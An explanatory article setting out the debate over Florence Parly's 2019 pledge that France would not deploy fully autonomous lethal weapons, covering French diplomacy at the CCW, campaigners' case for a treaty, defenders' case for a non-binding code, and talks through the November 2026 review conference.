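# Criticism and defence of Florence Parly's position on killer robots

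## What Parly said and what France proposed at the United Nations

Florence Parly was France's minister of the armed forces from 2017 to 2022. In April 2019 she pledged that France would not deploy fully autonomous lethal weapons, which opponents call killer robots. In the same period French diplomats declined to support a treaty banning such weapons. They proposed a political declaration instead, a joint statement by states that is not legally binding. Campaign groups called the two positions contradictory. Defenders replied that the major military powers would accept nothing stronger. Some scholars doubted that the pledge excluded any weapon France might want. Much of the dispute depends on how Parly described the weapons she renounced, and on how states make decisions in the UN forum where France wanted to regulate them.

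### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva convention

The Red Cross and the campaigners define an autonomous weapon broadly, as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Human Rights Watch (2024) uses nearly the same words, as does *Seize the opportunity for action*, a November 2013 statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a treaty. Specialists refer to identifying, selecting and attacking a target as the critical functions.

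The broad definition does not specify who planned the mission. For example, a commander might send a drone into a fixed area for one hour with a list of permitted target types. If the drone then finds and strikes those targets by itself, it is an autonomous weapon under this definition, however strict the commander's limits are.

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members meet in Geneva. The CCW consists of a general text and protocols that each deal with one kind of weapon or hazard, such as mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons or, since 1995, blinding lasers. States can therefore regulate a new weapon by adding a protocol, without creating a new treaty organisation. De Ganay and Gouttefarde (2020), in *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes*, a report by two members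 of the French National Assembly, counted 121 member states, including the United States, Russia and China. Non-governmental organisations may attend the meetings and speak but have no part in the decisions.

Members decide by consensus, which "allows a single country to block a proposal" (Human Rights Watch, 2021). Prizeman (2026), writing for the UN's disarmament office, observed that UN disarmament talks have traditionally sought consensus whatever the formal rules of the body. According to IFSH's *Majorities, Not Consensus*, a policy brief from a peace research institute in Hamburg, the CCW's rules of procedure do not prescribe a voting method but refer back to how states adopted the original convention. The UN's Office of Legal Affairs advised in 1995 that members were free to choose another procedure.

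The expert group that handles autonomous weapons has less leeway, because its 2018 mandate required it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018) reproduces that text in full. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (the campaign, from here on).

One state can use the rule to hold up other business as well as a treaty. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that in November 2024 Russia would agree to confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting only if the other members restricted observers' participation. The members met informally for three days instead.

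### The Saclay speech

On 5 April 2019 Parly spoke at DATA IA, an artificial intelligence institute on the Saclay plateau near Paris. She devoted most of the speech, *Intelligence artificielle et défense* (Parly, 2019), to the case for military AI. She wanted to use it to track ships that leave their usual routes, sort satellite images, clear mines, predict engine faults and respond to cyberattacks too fast for humans to handle alone. Killer robots took up about two of the speech's sixteen pages.

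Parly called killer robots SALA, from *système d'armes létal autonome* (lethal autonomous weapon system). She said they would act without any human supervision and could change the framework of the mission their commanders had set, or even give themselves new missions. She said that no such system existed in any theatre of operations, but that irresponsible states might build one some day and armed groups might get hold of it.

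Parly repeated the passage almost word for word in an English article for Defense News in December 2019. She wrote that "France refuses to entrust the decision of life or death to a machine" that acts with full autonomy and escapes all human control. She presented this as President Emmanuel Macron's position as well as her own. She argued that such systems contradict French principles and have "no operational interest" for a state whose forces obey international law, so France would not deploy any. Both at Saclay and in the article, she said that Terminator would not march in the military parade held in Paris on 14 July, the French national holiday.

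The pledge is narrower than the headlines it produced. Parly promised not to "deploy" machines outside all human control, but made no matching promise about research, manufacture or export. The drone with its one-hour mission and list of targets neither rewrites its orders nor assigns itself new ones. On a plain reading, it is therefore an autonomous weapon in the campaigners' sense but falls outside Parly's description of a SALA.

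Parly set out three principles for such weapons: respect for international law, sufficient human control, and the permanent responsibility of command. She said French weapons would remain subordinate to human command, whatever their degree of automation or autonomy. People would define and approve a system's operating rules, its rules for use and its rules of engagement. They would also exercise "sufficient" control over it once it was deployed, though she did not define "sufficient". She named the legal duties to distinguish combatants from non-combatants, keep force proportionate and minimise collateral damage, and said that AI would not change them. She also announced a stricter legal review of new weapons, involving programme directors, military staffs and lawyers.

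Parly also promised in the speech to set up a ministerial ethics committee, which she said would make France the first major military power with a permanent body for the ethics of new defence technology. She signed the order creating it that July. Under the Ministère des Armées' *Arrêté ARM/SGA/DAJ/D2P/BDOD portant création du comité d'éthique de la défense* (2019), the minister appoints all eighteen members, eight of them nominated by the chief of the defence staff, the head of procurement and the ministry's secretary-general. The chair must come from outside the ministry's serving personnel. The committee can choose its own subjects, but it may not examine matters directly tied to the conduct of operations, and the minister decides whether to publish its conclusions. The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) distinguishes SALA,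 which can depart from the limits their commanders set, from SALIA (*système d'armes létal intégrant de l'autonomie*), which have autonomous functions but stay within those limits.

Alongside the pledge, Parly said the ministry would spend 100 million euros a year from 2019 to 2025 on what she called the core of AI, a sum she had first announced a year earlier. She said the true figure was much higher because AI would be used in every weapons programme, from the Rafale fighter to naval combat. By 2023 the ministry would have a network of 200 AI specialists. One of her six investment priorities was "collaborative combat", in which aircraft, tanks, ships and drones exchange data and act together. She saw no conflict between this investment and the pledge because, in her view, a law-abiding army had no use for a SALA.

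Parly's one firm claim about international rules was that only the CCW could bring about regulation of military autonomous systems. She called it, in English, "altogether universal, credible and efficient" (the French *efficace* is closer to "effective"). The CCW has 121 members, compared with 193 in the United Nations, so it is not literally universal. Her claim makes better sense as a point about its membership, which includes the states most able to build the weapons.

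At Saclay, Parly neither endorsed nor rejected a treaty banning killer robots. She said an outright prohibition would not settle the questions, but she was talking about AI in critical systems generally, and driverless cars in particular. French diplomats made the case against a treaty, as did her ministry in written answers to parliament.

### French diplomacy from 2013 to 2018

France put the subject on the CCW's agenda. Its ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, chaired the annual meeting of 2013, and on 11 November he proposed a three-day informal meeting of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Members agreed on 15 November and extended the meeting to four days (Reaching Critical Will, 2013). The mandate was for discussion, with no commitment to negotiate. Simon-Michel told Arms Control Today that it was "too early to say" where the process would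 end (*Meeting Set to Discuss Autonomous Arms*, 2013). The campaign called the decision historic and in later years continued to credit France with starting the talks.

About 400 experts came to the first meeting in May 2014, which Simon-Michel again chaired. At the third meeting, in April 2016, France submitted a paper on the law. As de Ganay and Gouttefarde quote it, France would consider developing or using SALA only if these systems proved fully compliant with international law. A weapon that passed this test would therefore have been acceptable, at least on paper. According to a letter to Parly from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), French delegates repeated the condition in November 2017. Parly's 2019 pledge, "we will not deploy any", dropped the condition and so changed French policy, though it applied only to weapons beyond all human control.

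A formal Group of Governmental Experts had replaced the informal meetings by November 2017, when France and Germany submitted a joint working paper to its first session. They suggested that the group agree on a working definition of the weapons and issue a political declaration. They also wanted measures to build transparency and confidence between states, a committee of technical experts to advise the CCW, and eventually a code of conduct. The code would be "politically binding", meaning that governments would commit to it publicly but would not break any law by violating it.

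In the paper, France and Germany proposed less than the ban some states wanted, but more than several leading military powers were then willing to discuss. By the end of that month, twenty-two states wanted a ban, by Wareham's count, and France and Germany told them it was premature. The European Union, Belgium, Spain and Switzerland supported the Franco-German idea. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States strongly opposed discussing even politically binding measures.

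According to the think tank ECFR, Germany joined France in proposing a declaration as a first step partly because it wanted a common position and France was unwilling to support a full ban.

Macron gave his own view a few months later, in an interview with the magazine *Wired* in March 2018. The interviewer asked whether machines with artificial intelligence could ever be trusted to decide to kill without human intervention. "I'm dead against that," Macron replied, arguing that someone must always bear responsibility. He accepted "some automation" in some situations and thought a machine might prepare everything and reduce the uncertainties to nothing, but "the go or no-go decision should be a human decision". Axios' *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy* (2018) summarised this as opposition to "AI being used to kill", which is broader than what he said.

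Macron's answer is nonetheless stricter than Parly's speech in one respect, because he said a human should make the go or no-go decision. Parly ruled out machines that escape all human control, which would still allow a commander to set the limits beforehand and take no part in the individual strike. The interview doesn't make clear whether Macron meant that a human must decide on each attack separately, and Parly cited him as though the two positions were the same.

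### The written answers of early 2019

In December 2018 two deputies from the governing majority questioned Parly's ministry in writing about the apparent mismatch. Balanant (2018), in *Position de la France sur les armes létales autonomes*, contrasted Macron's categorical opposition with France's support for only a political declaration, and asked whether France wanted a total ban or just a legal requirement for some degree of human intervention. Toutut-Picard (2018), in *Systèmes d'armes létales autonomes*, asked whether the government would back a binding preventive treaty, as France had for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, and whether it planned a national law.

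The ministry gave both deputies the same answer on 19 March 2019, seventeen days before the Saclay speech. It said that opening negotiations on a ban immediately "ne serait pas la réponse pertinente" (would not be the appropriate response), for two reasons. First, the weapons had no international definition, and current technology gave no reason to expect them soon. Second, a ban would not work because the main powers with the industry and technology to build such systems would in all likelihood not ratify it. The ministry asked what a preventive norm would be worth if only the states least likely to be concerned shared it. It preferred a gradual approach through the CCW, and cited as the first result ten guiding principles that the expert group had drawn up in August 2018. It did not answer the question about a national law.

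This was the policy of the whole government. The foreign ministry had given almost the same reply on 29 January to another deputy, Lagleize, in *Interdiction des systèmes d'armes létales autonomes (robots tueurs)*. The second of the two grounds is stronger. States can negotiate a definition while writing a treaty, and often do, but they cannot make the major powers ratify it. However, the ministry was only predicting that those powers would refuse, and it offered no evidence beyond their known opposition.

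In November 2019 the CCW's members adopted the principles, now eleven, by consensus at their annual meeting. The principles affirm that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use force, and that the CCW is an appropriate place to address the subject. They prohibit nothing. France and Germany had already presented them as a political declaration under their Alliance for Multilateralism, as Article 36 (2019), a British disarmament organisation, noted. Foreign ministers from France, Germany and dozens of other countries endorsed the declaration at the United Nations on 26 September 2019. Human Rights Watch (2019) responded the same day that these states should start negotiating a ban.

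France has changed its position on the legal form of regulation since Parly left office. In a reply to a deputy published by the Assemblée nationale, the government supports a legally binding protocol to the CCW under which states would renounce fully autonomous systems and regulate partially autonomous ones. France also voted for a resolution on these weapons that Austria and other states brought to the UN General Assembly in 2024. It has kept Parly's position on the forum, and in a working paper that year it still described the CCW as "the most appropriate forum" (France, 2024).

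## The campaigners' case that a pledge without a treaty is not enough

On 3 April 2018, a year before Parly's Saclay speech, Mary Wareham wrote to her on behalf of Stop Killer Robots. Wareham's first concern was Man-Machine Teaming, a study programme that Parly had announced on 16 March. France's procurement agency would run it with the manufacturers Dassault Aviation and Thales to develop AI for combat aircraft. Dassault hoped to improve "decision-making autonomy and machine learning", among other things. Parly had said that the programme would keep a human in the decision loop at all times. Wareham asked how the resulting aircraft would maintain the campaign's standard of meaningful human control over identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

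The question was fair, since a promise to keep humans in the loop leaves open whether the crew would approve each shot. But the programme was a study of how crews might work with more autonomous machines, whereas Wareham assumed that the partnership would build autonomous aircraft.

The rest of Wareham's letter dealt with French policy. She quoted Macron's *Wired* interview of the previous week and wrote that the campaign remained "confused". If the president believed that a human must make the go or no-go decision, she could not see why France refused to support a law requiring it. French officials had told the campaign that they could not ban something that did not exist, and had suggested that the weapons might prove more accurate than those under human control. The second point does not answer Macron's own worry about the loss of responsibility, because greater accuracy would not restore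 it.

Wareham dismissed the declaration and code of conduct that France and Germany had proposed as "ineffective half-measures". She thought the two countries mainly wanted to be seen doing "something". She asked France to support negotiations on new international law and to adopt a national policy and legislation preventing the development of killer robots.

### Why the campaign wanted binding rules

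The campaign's French members made the argument at length in Stop Killer Robots' *Pourquoi la France doit s’opposer au développement des robots tueurs* (2018), which they published on 7 November, a few days before the first Paris Peace Forum. The author, Anne-Sophie Simpere, titled her chapter on France "Le trouble jeu de la France" (France's murky game). Tony Fortin of the Observatoire des armements, a French organisation that monitors the arms trade, called the French position "contradictory" in a Human Rights Watch press release (2018).

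Simpere opposed the weapons partly on moral grounds. She argued that machines have neither moral judgement nor compassion, and that letting them choose whom to kill violates the Martens clause, a rule of the law of war under which the "laws of humanity" and the "public conscience" govern whatever the treaties leave open. She also argued that no machine could match a human brain, then or in the foreseeable future, at telling fighters from civilians or weighing civilian harm against military gain. The French officials who expected better accuracy made the opposite prediction about the technology.

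She argues that, whichever forecast is right, victims might find nobody to hold to account, because a machine cannot form criminal intent and neither its programmer nor its commander can foresee everything it will do.

France's position was that existing humanitarian law already applied to autonomous weapons, and some states argued that weapons unable to comply with it would be illegal even without a new treaty. Simpere replied that humanitarian law governs only how armies use weapons and leaves states free to develop and produce them. States are supposed to review the legality of new weapons, but she noted that very few do and that each uses its own procedure. She also thought a political declaration would not fill these gaps.

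She also argued that a treaty affects countries that never sign it. Once a ban has stigmatised a weapon, investors avoid its manufacturers and export licences become harder to get. Her best example was the last American maker of cluster bombs, which stopped production in 2016 although the United States had not joined the convention banning them. The example addresses a doubt that Parly's ministry later raised, in March 2019, about a norm without the major powers. She also cited a tenfold fall in landmine casualties between the 1990s and 2013. This is weaker evidence, because mine clearance and the end of particular wars also affect casualties, and she acknowledged that they had risen again since.

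Simpere also documented a change in France's position. In May 2013 France told Christof Heyns, the UN expert who had recommended a moratorium on the weapons, that it neither had nor planned to acquire robotic weapons that could open fire autonomously. Jean-Yves Le Drian, then defence minister, gave a senator the same assurance that July. By 2016 French diplomats were calling a ban premature, and France was prepared to consider SALA that complied with the law.

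Parly's 2019 pledge reversed part of that shift, but it is narrower than Le Drian's 2013 assurance, which covered any robotic weapon that opens fire by itself. Parly's pledge covered only machines that escape all human control. France made each of these changes without needing any other state's consent, and a later minister could change the policy again. This is perhaps the strongest reason for wanting a treaty as well as a pledge, and it holds even if Parly was sincere.

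The French members ended by asking France to commit to negotiating a preventive ban, to specify the human control it required over the critical functions and in individual attacks, and to pass laws against developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons. Five months later, the Saclay speech met only part of the third request, with a commitment on deployment but no law.

### Answers to three French objections

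French diplomats had argued that autonomous weapons did not exist yet. Simpere answered that states had banned blinding lasers in a CCW protocol before anyone had used them on a battlefield. She thought a ban would be cheaper before the weapons existed, because no army would have stocks to destroy, and that waiting for the first victims would be immoral. The laser ban had not held back laser technology, including for other military purposes.

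The protocol on blinding lasers shows that states can prohibit a weapon in advance, but these lasers are a narrow category, which states could define by the injury they cause. Autonomy can be added to drones, ships, missiles or ground vehicles, and many armies want it for purposes other than killing without supervision. States also adopted the laser protocol within the CCW, where they normally decide by consensus, so it is weak evidence about a ban that the strongest military powers oppose.

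Simpere responded to the objection that no agreed definition existed by arguing that states settle definitions while they negotiate, as they had for landmines, chemical weapons and cluster munitions. She said states already agreed that humans must keep sufficient control over a weapon's critical functions, and could work out the rest in the treaty. She added that a political declaration would need agreed definitions too. This last point is hard to answer because it means the French objection also applies to France's own proposal.

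But she overestimated how much states already agreed on. They could all endorse "sufficient" control because nobody had said how much was sufficient. In *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes*, a report to the French National Assembly, Pribetich (2026) cited Yann Hwang, a former French representative in the CCW's expert group, who called technical definitions a sticking point in the talks so far. Those talks never had a mandate to negotiate a treaty, so they do not disprove her claim that a negotiation would settle the matter.

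The remaining objection was the lack of consensus for a treaty. Simpere accepted that powers such as Russia and the United States were opposed, but saw no reason why France couldn't take a different position. She counted 26 states in favour of a ban, including China, which wanted to prohibit only the use of the weapons. She said a majority of the CCW's members were ready to start negotiating, and she thought French support might help them make progress.

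Simpere concluded by recalling that France had changed its mind before. When talks on banning cluster munitions began, French officials called the weapons militarily indispensable and existing humanitarian law sufficient. France at first stayed out of the Oslo process, the negotiations that led to the ban, but later joined and signed the convention in 2008. By 2016 it had destroyed its stocks, more than two years ahead of schedule. Simpere credited pressure from financial institutions, deputies and civil society.

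The arguments over cluster munitions closely resemble the French arguments of 2018, and the episode shows that France can change its position after making such arguments. But states negotiated the cluster munitions ban outside the CCW, so the episode does not show how to get a treaty through it. Siding with the majority would have removed the inconsistency in France's position, but Russia could still have blocked a treaty in the CCW.

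### French weapons with autonomous functions

Simpere suspected that the ministry and the arms industry were tempted to join a race for killer robots. As support, she listed French weapons and research programmes. Some of them appear below, with the human role she described for each.

| System | Autonomous function | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| SAMP/T, missile defence | Detects targets and triggers a response | Activates the system |
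| Galix, protection for armoured vehicles | Responds by itself in its fully automatic version | None when a threat leaves the crew no time to act |
| F21, heavy torpedo | Detects and pursues targets by sound | Not described |
| Optio, ground robot with a 20 mm cannon | Locks on to a target | Gives the order to fire |
| Snibot, robotic sniper under development | Does not yet choose its own targets | Decides to fire |
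| nEUROn, unmanned aircraft programme | Detects, locates and recognises ground targets | Not described |

The list shows that France was already handing some critical functions to machines. When the crew has no time to intervene, Galix selects and responds to a threat without them, which is enough to make it an autonomous weapon under the broad definition. This makes it harder to argue that the subject was entirely hypothetical. For critics of the policy, nEUROn is the most troubling entry because it was meant to attack ground targets and its designers wanted it to find them autonomously.

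But the list does not show that France was building the machines Parly later renounced. SAMP/T and Galix are defensive, and humans decide when Optio and Snibot fire. According to Vie publique's government explainer *Systèmes d'armes autonomes* (2026), the 2020 parliamentary report by de Ganay and Gouttefarde did not regard missile interceptors as fully autonomous, because humans supervise them. Recognising a target is separate from deciding to attack it, so nEUROn's objectives do not show who would authorise a strike. Simpere herself wrote that killer robots did not yet exist, and presented the French systems as steps that made them more likely.

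Two years later, Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020) clarified how a treaty would treat such weapons. The treaty would cover every weapon that selects and attacks targets on the basis of sensor data, so that no problematic technology escaped regulation, but it would prohibit only those that crossed a threshold of acceptability. A missile defence system could therefore be regulated without becoming illegal.

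Simpere was more speculative about French motives than about the weapons, and she worded her explanation as a possibility. The ministry was "sans doute" (no doubt) afraid of falling behind, she wrote, and companies probably saw a chance to develop and export new products. Her most telling evidence came from experts at the prime minister's defence and security secretariat, who had written that robots with AI would inevitably take a place on the battlefield and that the ability to kill would be just an optional addition to dual-use machines.

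This shows that officials expected the technology to spread, but not that this expectation influenced the instructions French diplomats received in Geneva. The ministry's stated reason, that the main powers would not ratify a ban, could also explain the policy. France had also given up cluster munitions after calling them indispensable, so military interest has not always decided whether it keeps a weapon.

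### From Geneva to the General Assembly and back

The CCW's review conference of December 2021 ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, which changed what the campaigners asked of France. Bannenberg (2022) called this outcome a failure in *Encadrement des robots tueurs* and asked whether the negotiations should move outside the convention.

In January 2024, Fortin, Jeannerod and colleagues wrote on behalf of the Observatoire des armements, Human Rights Watch, Handicap International and Amnesty International France. France had just voted with 151 other states for the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and the campaigners wanted it to support treaty negotiations outside the CCW. They argued that a few countries, notably Russia and India, had repeatedly used the CCW's consensus rule to block what most members wanted, so another forum was "the only realistic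 way" to obtain strong legal standards soon. They described their aim as a treaty that would both ban and regulate autonomous weapons, which was different from how the French members had described theirs in 2018.

Moving the talks would solve the problem of the veto, but states that had refused a treaty in Geneva could decline to join one made elsewhere. Fortin and colleagues, like Simpere, relied on stigma to influence such states. They pointed out that Russia and Ukraine had aroused concern by using cluster munitions although neither belonged to the convention. The example shows that other governments disapproved, but also that stigma did not stop either army from using the weapons.

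The same disagreement divided French deputies on 17 June 2026, when the National Assembly's European affairs committee debated a resolution calling for binding rules. The Socialist deputy Pierre Pribetich, who wrote the resolution, listed France among the European states that had by then supported a binding instrument. He agreed that negotiations should take place in the CCW, but after thirteen years without any, he wanted willing states to go ahead in parallel. Pribetich also reported a warning from Pierre Fossier, the scientific director of Thales, that building crude autonomous weapons takes only limited resources. That makes rules more urgent, though armed groups would not feel bound by them.

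Constance Le Grip, from Macron's party, opposed a separate conference because she could not see what legal basis it would have. Aurélien Saintoul, of the left-wing La France insoumise, called France's insistence on the CCW hypocritical. He said everyone knew that Russia would refuse any progress there, so France could always blame someone else.

Saintoul also raised the question of whether autonomous weapons would let states outside a treaty win wars against those that had joined, a difficulty that campaigners seldom face so directly. He thought that states willing to negotiate had a responsibility to show that they would not be endangering themselves, but he did not say how they could do so.

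The committee adopted a compromise. In the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de résolution européenne en faveur d'un traité juridiquement contraignant* (2026), it asked France and the other members to seek negotiations in the CCW that November, but also called for a conference of like-minded states. It demanded a public clarification of the French position on autonomy in lethal weapons. At Le Grip's request, it excluded SALIA from its definition of an autonomous weapon. She had argued that the original wording might cover missile defences and targeting aids already in service or in development. Pribetich accepted the exclusion, although he had warned in his report that the French distinction was too formal. He wrote that states might build weapons just short of any limit and keep the ability to make them more autonomous quickly in wartime.

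In a declaration of 10 November 2026, France's independent human rights commission, the CNCDH (2026), called on France to work for an additional protocol on autonomous weapons within the existing forum, the CCW. Two days later, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that states would leave civilians dangerously exposed if they failed to act at the coming review conference. It had already argued in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text the expert group had adopted was a sufficient basis for starting negotiations.

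Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Loupia (2026) reported in *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité* that, under pressure from Russia, the members agreed only to prepare a text by 2028, with rules that might remain optional. According to Pribetich, France was by then on the side that Simpere had urged it to join in 2018, but the majority still could not obtain a treaty through the CCW.

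## The case for the French approach as pragmatic

Defenders of French policy had long expected this kind of deadlock in Geneva. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, a researcher, sat on the French delegation there from 2014 to 2016. In 2014 he proposed a non-binding code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and in a 2022 chapter he explained why he still thought such a code was the best result France could obtain. He wrote as a scholar, so his reasons are not always the government's.

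### Judging weapons by their effects

Jeangène Vilmer separated objections of principle from objections about consequences, and argued that most opponents object on principle. They believe a machine must never decide whom to kill, even if it would kill fewer civilians than a soldier, because this offends human dignity. He had already questioned this view in *Terminator Ethics* (2014) by asking whether opponents would still object if police robots fired rubber bullets at rioters.

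He preferred to judge weapons by their effects. If an autonomous weapon hit an enemy warship in mid-ocean without harming any civilians, he would find this less objectionable than the bombing of Aleppo, even though humans carried that out. He added that anyone who strictly insists on human decision would have to call the bombings of Guernica, Dresden and Hiroshima more "moral" than the strike at sea.

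These examples show that a human decision doesn't make an attack right. They are weaker evidence for letting machines decide, because they compare a careful use of a machine with some of the worst things human crews have done. Jeangène Vilmer's own standard, taken from the ethicist George R. Lucas, is fairer. He held that a machine should comply with international humanitarian law at least as well as humans would in the same circumstances. He thought it illogical to demand perfection from a machine, since soldiers also break that law.

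An army would find this standard hard to apply. It would need to know how often soldiers misidentify targets in comparable conditions, and how often the machine would do so against an enemy trying to deceive it. A software fault would also recur in every copy of the weapon.

Jeangène Vilmer took several practical dangers seriously, including a greater readiness to use force, an arms race, accidents and hacking. He thought swarms able to overwhelm air defences were probably the gravest risk. He worried less than Simpere about responsibility. Autonomy divides it among manufacturers, controllers, buyers and users, which he thought made it harder to establish but not impossible.

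His argument supports French diplomacy better than it supports Parly's stated reasons for the pledge. He rejected the kind of objection she made when she refused to entrust life and death to a machine. But he shared her practical view that armies would have no use for a weapon beyond all human control, and he expected that no such weapon would ever exist.

### A code of conduct in place of a ban

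Jeangène Vilmer called a preventive ban "illusoire" (illusory) because the great powers opposed it. About thirty states wanted one, most of them small countries of the global South. But he also thought the talks could not end with nothing, since that would waste years of work, especially for France, which had started the talks. The remaining option was a non-binding text.

He applied the term SALA to any weapon that chooses and engages targets by itself in a changing environment, so his four-rule code would cover far more than the machines Parly renounced.

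Under the first, armies would use these weapons only against targets that are military by nature, such as military vehicles and weapon systems. Humanitarian law also lets them attack civilian objects that have become military objectives through their location or use, but Jeangène Vilmer would not leave that judgement to a machine. A machine would therefore never have to decide whether an ambulance had lost its protection, but it might still have to judge whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians nearby, because a tank parked beside a school is still a military target.

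The second rule reduces that danger by limiting where armies use the weapons. Jeangène Vilmer considered them suitable under water, at sea, in the air and in space, but not in cities. He called it sophistry to demand a total ban on the grounds that machines cannot tell civilians from fighters, because some battlefields have no civilians. This is a good argument against a total ban, but the campaign's 2020 treaty proposal did not seek one. Civilians also use the sea and the air, in fishing boats and airliners.

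Under the third rule, a machine that met something unexpected would stop and consult its commanders. Jeangène Vilmer saw that an enemy could paralyse the weapon by staging unexpected situations. He considered giving a human a remote veto over firing, but the weapon would then no longer be fully autonomous.

Finally, armies would use the weapons' autonomy only when humans could not decide, because they lacked time or communications had failed. This rule conflicts with the third, since a weapon acting alone because its radio link has failed cannot consult anyone. The exception could also become the norm in a war with heavy jamming and very fast missiles.

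### The parliamentary report of July 2020

Fabien Gouttefarde and Claude de Ganay, the deputies who wrote the 2020 parliamentary report, expected the exception to grow. Gouttefarde told the National Assembly's defence committee that humans could no longer stay in the loop against hypervelocity weapons. He added that the drones escorting Europe's planned combat aircraft might have to reduce or cut their data links to avoid interception, and would then need some autonomy.

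The two deputies presented their conclusions on 22 July 2020, after interviewing officers, officials, manufacturers, researchers and campaigners and travelling to Washington and Brussels (*Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées*, Assemblée nationale, 2020). They mainly feared that the debate on killer robots would hamper military AI and cause France to decline in technology, industry and strategy. They thought the United States, China and Russia were already ahead. Gouttefarde warned against improving the candle while others invented electricity. Another deputy, Christophe Blanchet, quoted them as telling a newspaper that the European Union would never catch up if it alone accepted a moratorium.

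They supported France's opposition to fully autonomous weapons. But they wanted to keep the talks in the CCW, because a separate treaty process would in practice leave out the United States, China and Russia. They backed the Franco-German plan for a strong political commitment, with regular reviews of each country's technological developments. They said an international agreement seemed "à portée de main" (within reach).

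Their warning of decline is a better argument against a broad ban than against a narrow one. They defined a SALA as a weapon that chooses and engages targets alone in a changing environment, and that humans can bring back under control only by destroying it. Gouttefarde thought such a weapon unlikely ever to exist, because it might turn on its makers. France would lose little by joining a ban on a weapon that no army wanted. The risk would come from a treaty that also restricted research into partial autonomy. Gouttefarde said Austria and many campaigners favoured such a treaty. France could have proposed a binding ban on SALAs alone without endangering that research.

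### What moderation achieved between 2019 and 2023

The deputies based much of their optimism on the eleven guiding principles the CCW's members adopted in 2019. These cover, among other things, the legal review of new weapons and protection against cyberattacks. Gouttefarde told the committee that the principles also forbade weapons in human form, but the relevant principle is only that states should not attribute human qualities to the technology. Jeangène Vilmer acknowledged that the principles' wording on human responsibility was open to several interpretations.

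Another deputy, André Chassaigne, asked whether the principles were enforceable. Gouttefarde replied that they were political and not legally binding, but that every member had adopted them. He hoped that this soft law would become a treaty, and said that France would not object to somewhat more binding instruments based on the principles. Their adoption was a success for French diplomacy and shows that the great powers would accept a moderate text. It is weaker evidence that they would accept new limits, because the principles largely restated their existing obligations.

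The review conference of December 2021 tested this hope. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* lists France's ambassador, Yann Hwang, as president, a position that gave France unusual influence over the proceedings. The members still couldn't agree on new rules. Jeangène Vilmer treated eight years without consensus as a reason to seek a code instead of a ban. But the members had not agreed on a code either, so the failure also counts against the deputies' forecast that an agreement was close.

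In July 2022 France became more specific, joining Germany, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden in proposing a two-tier approach. States would outlaw fully autonomous weapons operating completely outside human control, and would regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. The proposed ban closely matches Parly's pledge, so France was now asking other states to accept the limit she had set for French forces. This weakened the charge that France had one policy at home and another in Geneva.

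Pressure was also growing outside the CCW. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). They wanted states to finish negotiating by 2026. France voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject that December.

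France stayed in the CCW after this vote. France's *Working Paper* (2024) states that completing the work there offered "the best chance" of an effective framework. In 2023, the CCW's members had given their expert group the new task of drafting, by consensus, the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". States that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could therefore work on the same text.

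### The call for negotiations in 2025 and 2026

By September 2025 France considered that text ready for negotiation. Brazil delivered the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) on behalf of 39 CCW members, including France, with three observer states in support. According to Moyes (2025), in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, Germany and twelve other NATO members also joined. The United States, Russia, China, India and the United Kingdom did not. The 42 states offered to negotiate "an instrument" within the CCW, without specifying whether it would be legally binding.

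Moyes, writing for Article 36, directed most of his criticism at the British government, which had called the CCW the best chance of progress but would not support negotiations there. A government may therefore argue for the CCW because it wants the great powers to join, or because it knows they can stop a treaty there.

The forum was also fragile. Its annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, as Reaching Critical Will noted. In March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, told Al-Monitor (2026) that states were struggling to reach consensus even on non-binding elements. He saw a risk that some countries would pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW failed.

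The number of states ready to negotiate kept growing. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 by 4 September 2026. Seventy of these were CCW members, a majority of the 128 at the time. Some had not explicitly endorsed a legally binding instrument.

The expert group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of the next day. Russia and the United States accepted a description of lethal autonomous weapons and a requirement for human judgement and control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced major last-minute changes, including the removal of important paragraphs. France welcomed the report but listed subjects that still needed work. One was how far a weapon may modify the parameters of its own mission, which is central to Parly's description of a SALA. Her pledge depends most on this question, which the members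 had not settled when they agreed on the text.

### The review conference of November 2026

On the first day of a September meeting to prepare for the review conference, France's ambassador asked members to endorse the expert group's report and adopt a new mandate "to discuss a future instrument", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). The next day the French delegation said that this "could be a mandate for negotiations", but that it would work with everyone on a mandate that could win consensus.

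| State | What it wanted from the next mandate |
|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiation of a protocol, and no further mandate for discussion alone |
| Switzerland | Negotiations aimed at a legally binding instrument, possibly with some politically binding parts |
| France | A mandate that could allow negotiations, or another that could win consensus |
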